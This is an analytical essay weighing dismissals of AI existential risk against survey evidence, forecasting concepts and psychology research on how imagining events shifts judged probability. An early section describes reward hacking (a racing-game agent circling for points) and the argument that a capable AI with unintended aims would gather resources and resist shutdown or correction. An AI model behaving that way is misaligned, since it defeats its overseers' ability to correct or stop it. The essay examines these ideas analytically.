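# Is existential risk from AI mere speculation? Judging the dismissal and weighing intuition in forecasts

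## State the dismissal precisely

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. In 2014, before today's chatbots, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark warned that the long-term impact of AI would depend on whether anyone could control it at all, as Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title summarizes its argument.

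The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said on British television that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Philip Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026).

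The argument behind these warnings doesn't depend on a machine being malicious or conscious. Developers train an AI system towards a target they can measure, and that target may differ from what they want. In an example from Brookings, developers rewarded an agent for collecting points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points. This is harmless in a game, but a system far more capable than people, with an aim its makers did not intend, would have reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown or correction, since almost any aim is easier to reach for a system that is still running. It would also be better at planning than the people trying to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares add an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research faster and faster until one of them outstrips all of humanity. In *More Was Possible*,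 a critical review of their book, Clara Collier, who is herself worried, calls this probably the most controversial premise among people who take the danger seriously, many of whom worry without relying on it.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults across the United States, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In that survey, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% said they were very concerned and another 35% said they were somewhat concerned. Max Roser cites the 73% total in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people accept the argument above. In the same survey, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The figure also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is,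 since someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned.

Politics also seems to affect people's answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. A sceptic can fairly cite that split, because growing knowledge of the technology would presumably have changed both groups' answers.

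### Science fiction, ignorance and missing evidence

People who reject the fear tend to make several complaints in one breath, and the complaints call for different answers.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in July 2026 that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense" and that policymakers should not let "science fiction" drive AI policy. Joshua Hong, who reports this in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026), adds that Nvidia sells more chips when AI development runs at full speed, though a shift to security against rogue agents would also increase sales. Hostile reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares also used the science fiction label. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, found "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" in their work. A reviewer in The Listener observed that this warning has appeared in science fiction for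 more than 100 years.

A scenario's origin in fiction is little reason to reject it. Jules Verne wrote a novel about travellers going round the Moon roughly a century before astronauts did so. People can also apply the science fiction label to the wrong scenario. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, told Claire Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that the fear that these systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up is "complete and absolute nonsense". One can agree with him and still accept the argument about unintended aims, which doesn't involve an uprising. James Ball makes a better objection, that the book skips over how such an AI would come about and why safeguards would inevitably fail. His objection doesn't depend on whether the scenario resembles science fiction.

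The charge of ignorance comes in conflicting versions. Lehmann, in the same interview, described the Bay Area's fears as "informed by science fiction as opposed to engineering". The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz said in Freethink's *Technology expert tells us why the AI "doomer" narrative is all wrong* that he grew calmer the more he spoke with "the people who are actually putting this stuff into practice". On this view, people who work closely with AI know enough not to worry. But Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the leading companies do worry. He doubts that they have "broad expertise about how the world works", and says they know nothing about war. Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) appeared under the claim that work in the industry makes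 people "less reliable commentators, not more". A critic who cites the calm of some practitioners as evidence cannot then dismiss the alarm of others because of where they work.

Yann LeCun makes an extreme version of the charge. Emily Forlini reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) that he is not worried "at all" about extinction and calls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded", while Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are deeply concerned. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so a failure to understand neural networks is unlikely to explain why the other two disagree with him.

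Some dismissals appeal to a lack of evidence. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington policy institute, called the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary that seems to date from 2023. Huang said in September 2026 that the fears were "not grounded on science", according to Brendan Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*. Such remarks combine two claims. The first is that nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, which is true, and would stay true of any extinction until it was under way. The second is that nothing anyone has observed makes the catastrophe more probable. This claim is about how existing systems behave, so it can go out of date. For example, Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents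 were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician, but that statement is now out of date.

The dismissal is a reason for not engaging with the danger, but some well-known sceptics do engage with it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, opens with a "well-known Hollywood plotline" but then argues that AI systems depend on people for energy, chips and repair. It says they could do without people only once everything from mining to chip factories ran itself, and that the long road to such an economy would give people many chances to notice and intervene. It concludes that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is "extremely unlikely" but "not an impossibility". Andrew Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, likened the fear to old panics about elevators and cars, then said he had a duty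 to keep an open mind and would talk to people who disagreed with him.

### The dismissal as an argument

Nobody quoted here states the whole of it, though Kantrowitz comes close. Assembled from its parts, it runs:

1. People who fear an AI catastrophe understand the technology less well than people who do not.
2. Their estimates of the risk rest on imagining a catastrophe.
3. Imagining a catastrophe makes it seem more likely than it is.
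4. So everyone else should disregard their estimates.

The premise about understanding compares worried people with unworried people, so its truth depends on which people are compared. Few American adults of any opinion could explain how developers train a language model, so the ignorance of the worried 73% supports the premise only if the unworried 25% know more. Surveys of AI researchers allow a more useful comparison, between worried and unworried people with similar training.

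Without the word "only", the premise about imagination does not support the dismissal. Anyone who thinks about an unprecedented event has to imagine it, including someone who concludes that it will not happen. An estimate would lose credibility if imagination were its only basis.

Lewis and Kantrowitz mostly explain why scary stories spread, rather than whether imagination makes people overestimate the risk. Lewis writes that a bias in human cognition gives scary stories a larger audience than happy ones, and Kantrowitz says that "fear sells". Both may be right, but the premise requires a claim about the probabilities people assign, because a story can win a huge audience without anyone in that audience misjudging a probability.

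The step from the premises to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. If all three premises are true, the worried give estimates that are too high, which is normally a reason to lower the estimates. To justify discarding them, a critic must add either that the corrected risk is too small to matter or that the estimates carry no information. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued something close to the second claim where policy is concerned, and their argument does not depend on anyone's ignorance.

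### Subjective probability, calibration, odds and reference class

Philip Ball complained that Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". He is right about one kind of probability, such as the chance of a house fire, which an insurer estimates by counting houses and fires. But a *subjective probability* is a number for how strongly a person expects something, whether or not there is anything to count. For example, a woman might think it 70% likely that her neighbour will sell her a strip of his garden, even though nobody has ever asked him before. She can use that estimate to decide how much to spend on plans for a greenhouse before she asks. Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, and so is Huang's when he says that there is a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030.

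Such numbers can be tested for *calibration*, the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 30% if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which they announced a 30% chance of rain. The test needs many outcomes, because a single day can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. There is no series of outcomes for human extinction, so the most anyone can do is check a forecaster on other questions and hope that the skill carries over.

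The *odds* of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A commuter who has a 20% chance of missing her train faces odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Odds are convenient for corrections because one can multiply or divide them. If Hubinger's estimate is 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. If vivid imagining had inflated those odds tenfold, the corrected odds would be 1 to 90, a probability of about 1.1%. If it had inflated them a thousandfold, they would be 1 to 9,000, or roughly 0.01%. Both factors are invented, but they show that we can conclude very little from "imagination exaggerates" without knowing by how much.

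A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. If a builder promises a new kitchen in three weeks but the last five kitchens on the street took about seven, the homeowner might plan for seven. She might have got a different answer from this builder's own past jobs, and she can't determine from the records which set to use. Lewis estimates the danger of AI from a class of failed alarms, including a 1964 famine forecast, the population bomb and peak oil. He leaves out nuclear weapons, which he regards as the only technology that has ever posed an existential risk, but he would have included them if he had started from a class of very powerful technologies.

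### The reply

Defenders of the worried can grant that people exaggerate. Their case also has premises:

1. An event without precedent has no frequency for anyone to count.
2. People who must decide what to do about it still have to judge how likely it is.
3. An informed person's judgement can carry information about that likelihood, even if the person cannot state every step behind it.
4. Those who put the risk at or near zero are relying on judgement of the same kind.
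5. So reliance on intuition is no ground for discarding one side's estimates and keeping the other's.

Some of those who dismiss the risk can fairly be accused of relying on intuition too. Huang gave no calculation for his estimate of zero. Ng wrote of AI, "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction". Treating that as evidence of safety would be reasoning from what one can imagine, as people do when they fear a disaster because they can picture it. Ng, to his credit, treated it as a reason to ask around. The accusation doesn't apply to Richards and colleagues, who gave their reasons, and it applies only weakly to Lewis, who can point to a track record of past alarms, however he chose it.

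Another part of the reply concerns the messenger's character. Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, traces Yudkowsky's fear to an obsession with death. David Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a person can be "overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* likewise holds that the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct.

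That holds for arguments but not for testimony. Anyone can examine the reasoning about unintended aims without knowing who first wrote it down, and a failed prediction about nanotechnology doesn't make it wrong. But a reader who hears only "more than 10%", with no reasoning, has to rely on the speaker, so critics are right to ask about the speaker's knowledge, record and motives. They should ask the same questions about anyone who answers "zero".

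Treating both sides equally does not make either side's numbers reliable. If intuition about unprecedented events is worthless, then the 10% and the zero are both worthless, and the reply shows only that neither side has the better estimate. To show more than that, its defenders need their third premise, that an informed judgement without stated steps can still track how likely something is. People commonly acquire that kind of judgement by making many similar calls and finding out which were wrong, and nobody has been able to do that with human extinction.

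## Check whether worried people understand the technology less

Not all worried people understand AI less than unworried people do, as the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun shows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 20% and LeCun's as less than 0.01%. The estimates on that list don't all refer to the same event, but different definitions are unlikely to explain why one is more than 2,000 times the other. Still, two famous people tell us little about everyone else, and worried people could understand AI less on average.

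The answer depends on what counts as understanding AI. It can mean knowing how developers build a model, by adjusting the billions of numbers inside a neural network until its output improves. It can mean knowing what the latest models can do, which changes every few months and may be more familiar to a heavy user than to a professor. Or it can mean knowing the arguments about risk, such as why a system with an unintended aim might resist shutdown, and what critics say in reply. Someone can have one kind of knowledge without the others, like an engineer who trains models but has never read those arguments, or a philosopher who has read them all but can't train a model.

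### People who build AI

The largest body of evidence about people who know how to build models comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, giving each participant one of three questions about extinction. The most general asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). It is much higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers. About 47% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. These answers are three years old, but *Large language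 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still uses them as the benchmark for what researchers think.

Grace and colleagues found little sign that knowing how to build AI makes people less worried about it. Among all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The share was similar among the most accomplished researchers, at 59% for those with more than 1,000 citations and 56% for those with more than 10,000. It was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent over 20 years in their current field, which gives sceptics some support, though not much. On the extinction questions, researchers in universities and in industry had the same median, 5%.

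Researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought about it little. The authors warn that people may think hard about a danger because it already worries them. A larger gap reported in their appendix is best not relied on, because two tables there conflict. One shows that 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had not, put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. The other gives a median of 5% for that outcome in both groups, but if 71% of one group had answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too.

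One survey result supports the dismissal. Most of the 671 researchers asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely from misunderstanding AI research, with 44% answering "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely". Only 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". However, the question covered every sort of future risk, and the respondents came from the same pool that gave extinction a median probability of 5%. A researcher can think that other people's fears of AI are mostly confused and still fear it for better reasons.

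The reliability of the 5% figure is disputed because only 15% of the people contacted took part. A critic can argue that researchers who worry about AI are more likely to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future, so a full count would give a lower number. To prevent this, the survey team paid participants $50, sent several reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", although the emails linked to the team's earlier surveys, which could have revealed more. The team also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People in industry and highly cited researchers were underrepresented, but most such traits had no clear link with views about the outcome. The comparison therefore can't reassure us much, because two groups may match on citations and still disagree about extinction.

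A better reply is that only about 10% of participants said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. If people already worried about AI had been especially likely to take part, that share would presumably be larger. But Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, which drew on researchers who had published at two of the same conferences and had a response rate of about 20%. Its median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The median was 5% in the Grace surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, so a change in opinion over time doesn't easily explain the difference. The true median for the whole field could well be 2% or 3%.

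The error would have to be far bigger for the dismissal to be right. Across the three extinction questions, roughly 1,200 published AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Non-response may mean that they are a smaller share of their profession than the survey suggests, but it doesn't change that number, and nobody can plausibly say that these researchers don't know how developers build a model.

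AI researchers don't necessarily know where the technology is going. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Such a large shift in little more than a year suggests that skill at building models doesn't bring a firm grasp of what they will soon be able to do. "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI", which reports the 2023 survey, describes its participants as experts in AI research and not in forecasting.

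### People who know the arguments

The Grace survey didn't test whether researchers knew the case for worry. Severin Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of his final sample of 111 were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems reliable and keep them under control. He recruited most of the safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that supported his own work.

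Field found that opinions tended to cluster into two sets. People with the "controllable tool" view believed that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off if they behaved badly, and that talk of catastrophe was generally overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These were tendencies, and some people held opinions from both sets. Of the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

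He then asked the experts how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. The argument for worry relies on this idea, so an expert who has never come across it has missed an important part of that argument.

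Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and the real figure is higher if anyone in the 63% chose "heard of it". Quoting the abstract therefore understates how familiar the experts were with the term.

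The least concerned experts were the least familiar with AI safety terms. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn our AIs off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. But the most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with machine learning, so each camp can argue that the other hasn't studied part of the subject.

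Neither side should rely heavily on this evidence. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The finding about machine learning is also weak, since the sample contained only about ten safety researchers, and Field says they scored lower mostly on harder terms such as "Markov random fields". A person could understand well how companies train a chatbot without knowing that statistical technique.

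His test also measured the experts' vocabulary, by their own rating. One of the four safety terms was "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone who knows that phrase has probably read Yudkowsky or people near him, but has not necessarily weighed the case for and against a catastrophe. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. Just over half the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although most had little or no familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the term for this idea.

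### The public

Most worried people are not researchers, and the dismissal is more plausible when applied to the public. The evidence partly supports it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) gave 1,000 people a 17-question test of their knowledge of AI, which is better than asking people to rate themselves. They then asked how strongly participants feared that AI would turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or leave them unable to connect with each other. People with lower scores were more afraid.

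The effect was small. Each extra correct answer was associated with a drop of 0.09 points on a seven-point scale of fear, and the paper's statistics imply that test scores account for only about 1% of the differences between people. Three of the four fears don't involve anyone's death. The study's other findings don't fit a simple explanation based on ignorance. Low scorers were more eager to use AI, apparently because it seemed magical to them, and they thought it less capable than high scorers did at jobs such as driving a car or writing a news article. So if they were more afraid than others, it wasn't because they overestimated what AI can do.

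Other studies had different results, partly because they measured different things. Travis M.'s *Study Report*, a survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking in October 2025, found that people's ratings of their own AI knowledge didn't predict their overall concern and had no notable link to concern about superintelligence. Only ten participants called themselves experts, so the survey couldn't show whether real expertise makes a difference. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes a study in which people more familiar with technology viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), people with low AI literacy were less hopeful than others but had much the same fears.

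Some kinds of knowledge go with more worry. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reports that people with a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable, while practical skill with AI had no such effect. As in Field's result, the people who had studied the objections were the ones who shared them. According to The Next Web's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most*, about 43% of Germans with very strong AI knowledge expected AI to take over their work soon, a higher share than among those who knew less. The question was about jobs, so the headline overstates the result if read as a finding about extinction.

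Concern about AI may not fall steadily as people gain experience with it. Grace and colleagues compared their survey of AI researchers with a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of American voters. Voters who had tried AI were generally less concerned about its effects than voters who hadn't, but the researchers, who had far more experience than either group, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so this is only weak evidence. If the pattern is real, it would explain why someone who grows calmer after a few months with a chatbot might wrongly assume that the people who built it are even calmer.

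In one survey, the public thought serious harm from AI short of extinction was less likely than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, the public and *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The public put the chance at 35%, the median expert at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%.

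The public gave the lowest of those figures, whereas one would expect the highest if people feared AI because they knew little about it. But the event is very far from extinction. A single train crash could reach 50 deaths, and a cyberattack could do $100 billion of damage without killing anybody. The forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. Someone might consider such an event almost certain within 25 years and still regard extinction as absurd. For a *global catastrophe*, which the institute defines as the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years, its summary gives the experts' forecasts but no figure for the public. The gap therefore shows that ordinary people don't overestimate every danger from AI relative to experts, but leaves open whether they overestimate the largest one.

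It is also unclear whether knowledge of AI produced the gap. The superforecasters, who were chosen for their forecasting record, gave a higher figure than the AI experts. They may have been better at noticing that 24 years is a long time and that either the deaths or the damage alone would be enough.

### Who goes into AI, and who goes into AI safety

People choose their careers partly because of what they already believe, which weakens all these comparisons between experts. Suppose that 1,000 computer science graduates have learned the same things, and that 200 of them worry about extinction. Of those 200, 100 refuse to work on AI at all, 50 go into safety research, and 50 join the 800 unworried graduates in building models. Surveys would then find that about 6% of the builders were worried, compared with all of the safety researchers. It would look as though building AI had calmed people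 down, or safety research had frightened them, when nobody had changed their mind.

After ten years, the groups would also differ in what they knew. The safety researchers would know what instrumental convergence was but would have forgotten some of their machine learning, while the builders would know more machine learning and less about instrumental convergence. Field found this pattern, which could arise even if neither kind of knowledge affected how worried people are.

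Selection can also raise researchers' estimates of the risk. People who think AI will never amount to much have little reason to spend a career on it, so the field may attract those who expect it to become extremely powerful, which is part of the case for worry. Kestin and Soares note that technical knowledge could raise the estimates by showing researchers how hard the problems are, while career choice and confidence that the problems are solvable could lower them. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say which is larger. A critic who corrects the 5% median downwards because worried people are more likely to answer surveys should also consider correcting it upwards, since some worried people never entered the field.

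Members of the public choose what to read about AI, even though they don't choose a profession based on their view of extinction. Somebody who finds AI exciting will probably learn more about it and score better on a test than somebody who finds it creepy and stays away. The link Tully and colleagues found between low scores and fear may owe as much to fear keeping people from learning as to ignorance making them afraid.

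A correlation between worry and ignorance would not be enough to justify the dismissal, which assumes that ignorance causes the worry. If it does, people should worry less as they learn more, and we can test that by teaching them something and seeing whether their estimates change. In a small test, Field randomly assigned his experts to read either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but by too little to rule out chance. About 20 people read each passage, for no more than five minutes, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The result is still weak evidence against Field's own suggestion that sceptics are mostly people who haven't encountered the arguments. Newcomers to the subject did become more worried at a Harvard talk that Kestin and Soares studied, though they had heard mainly from one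 side.

Nobody seems to have tested the dismissal by teaching worried people how developers build AI systems and then asking them to estimate the risk again.

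## Allow for what imagining an event does to its judged probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and on the whole they have found that it does. They studied elections, football and illness rather than the end of humanity. The dismissal also depends on a stronger claim, that people who imagine an AI catastrophe end up judging it too probable. The studies don't show this, because a judged probability can rise and still be too low.

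The theory comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1973 described the *availability heuristic*, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. A woman whose neighbour's boiler has just burst may think that boilers often burst, because she can recall a case at once. This shortcut usually works, since common events are easier to remember than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable.

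Human extinction has never happened, so anyone judging its likelihood has to imagine it rather than recall past cases. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily think of a story that ends in it, which Tversky and Kahneman called the *simulation heuristic*. A man who misses his train by a minute can easily imagine having caught it, and feels that he nearly did. If he misses it by an hour, he has to imagine far more of the morning going differently, and catching the train seems a remote possibility.

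### Elections, football and an invented illness

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*). Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did, though neither group had learned anything new about the voters.

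This result supports the dismissal less than it first seems to. The students judged whichever outcome they imagined to be more likely, so imagining a good outcome should have the same effect. Someone who pictures a future in which AI cures diseases and everyone survives should find that future more plausible afterwards. So should an executive who plans products for customers in 2035, since that involves imagining that those customers will be alive.

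Carroll also asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match held after the regular season. But imagining had no such effect on the win-loss record they predicted. Perhaps predicting a record made the students think about particular opponents. If so, imagination may influence a forecast less when people have something definite to count.

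Other experiments from the period had similar results. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of work from 1985) describes a study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in which people imagined either winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Both groups came to believe more strongly that the event they imagined could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. That effect on behaviour isn't an error about probability, since imagining the service may simply have made them want it.

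Sherman and his co-authors then studied events that are hard to imagine. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Imagining the illness made it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, but trying to imagine it made it seem less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. The students apparently took their difficulty as a sign that they wouldn't fall ill.

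Human extinction by AI could belong in either group. People who have seen the *Terminator* films can easily picture robots hunting survivors, but many people who hear the argument about unintended aims ask how a computer program would actually kill everyone. Those who can't think of an answer may put the risk too low for the same reason that others put it too high. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper attributes this partly to the fact that people avoid thinking about death and have a poor grasp of exponential growth. The test measured what moves people to act rather than what they think probable, so it doesn't show that they underestimate the risk, but it does give some reason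 to doubt that the idea of extinction has an undue influence on the public.

### Temporarily assuming that the story is true

Ease of imagining may not fully explain the effect. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and argued that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true. They then ask how well it would account for what they know and neglect the alternatives. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it. This fits Carroll's finding that students who both imagined and explained an outcome gave the same forecasts as those who only imagined it, since both groups had already assumed it happened. Tešić and Hahn likewise write that research has consistently found people more confident in an event after reading an explanation for it.

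Suppose a reader assumes AI will destroy humanity in 2040 and looks back at the present from there. Companies are racing each other, their safety methods are imperfect, and some of their staff are frightened, all of which fits that outcome. But these facts may fit almost as well with a future in which nothing terrible happens, because companies also raced each other to build aircraft, and some engineers were frightened then too. A reader who never imagines the peaceful future won't notice this. A sceptic can make the same mistake by assuming that AI is another overhyped product and finding that everything fits that too.

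A question can make people adopt an assumption without asking them to imagine anything. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) proposed that people overestimate the chance of an outcome when a question supplies both the outcome and a condition for it. Their example is the question of how likely the price of oil is to exceed $85 a barrel if Iran stops supplying oil. Once people have read the outcome, they notice the features of the condition that would lead to it. Questions about AI often have this form. For example, the research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment "if humanity develops" it.

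That informal survey, reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, also shows how much alternatives matter. Participants gave a probability before and after reading an argument that AI was dangerous. In the first round, each argument had counterarguments listed under it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. In the main round, which had about 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. The first round was very small, and people who read a list of objections may lower their answers because they think the surveyors want them to. Still, the change is in the direction one would expect from Koehler's account.

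Anyone estimating the risk can allow for this effect by writing two equally detailed accounts of the same decades, one in which AI causes a catastrophe and one in which it doesn't. The second would explain who noticed the danger, what they did about it and why it worked. If only one account comes easily, that may be because they have read many versions of it and none of the other.

More detail can make an event seem less likely. In 13 experiments, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people lowered their estimate of an outcome after learning the probabilities of the separate routes to it. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and lists five separate routes to it, each with a 2% chance, its readers may think the catastrophe less likely than people who saw only the total. This is roughly the opposite of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable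 than a simpler event that it includes. Critics who say that vivid detail inflates estimates should therefore ask whether the detail came with numbers.

### Covid and cyberattacks

The experiments on elections and contests show that imagining an event changes how likely people judge it to be, but they can't show how far those judgements were from the truth. Researchers could measure that error for Covid, a new danger whose death rate scientists could soon estimate. For *Imagining the Future* (2025), Bordalo, Burro and colleagues surveyed 4,525 Americans in three rounds between May and December 2020, before vaccines were available, and asked how many out of 1,000 infected people in various groups would die.

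The median answer was 3.3% and the mean was 8.6%, while scientists at the time put the rate at about 0.68%. The middle half of the answers ran from 1.2% to 11%, so at least three-quarters of these answers were too high. This is probably the best evidence for the dismissal's claim about imagination, because the danger was frightening and unfamiliar and there was a reasonably good figure to compare the guesses with.

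Young respondents overestimated their own risk of dying if infected, while old respondents underestimated theirs. Those aged 18 to 30 gave a median of 2% and a mean of 8%, when their actual risk was about 0.01%. Those aged 69 and over gave a median of 1% and a mean of 3.6%, when theirs was about 4.7%. The survey asked for deaths out of 1,000, so the smallest whole number above zero was ten times a young person's actual risk. That can't explain why the typical young respondent was wrong by a factor of 200, or why old respondents gave lower estimates than young ones despite being in far more danger.

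Bordalo and colleagues explain these mistakes with a model of memory. When people judge a risk, they either recall a statistic or draw on their experiences, including things they have learned from the media. Which experiences they recall depends on how similar each one is to the event in question. A memory's chance of coming to mind is its similarity to the event divided by the total similarity of all the person's memories, so memories compete with one another. A person then uses the recalled memory to imagine the event, which is easier when the two are more alike. If θ stands for how much someone relies on experience, then:

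estimate = (1 − θ) × statistic + θ × average ease of imagining the event

Suppose a man has two relevant memories, his uncle's death from pneumonia, with a similarity of 0.6 to a Covid death, and the loss of a job, with a similarity of 0.2. He will think of his uncle 75% of the time. If that memory lets him imagine a Covid death with a strength of 8%, and the lost job doesn't help him at all, his estimate of the death rate from experience will be 6%. If he had three more memories as dissimilar as the lost job, such as military service, a divorce and a burglary, he would think of his uncle only 43% of the time, and his estimate would fall to about 3.4%. He would have learned nothing about Covid, but the extra memories would make him less likely to recall his uncle's death. The authors call this *interference*. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows their model.

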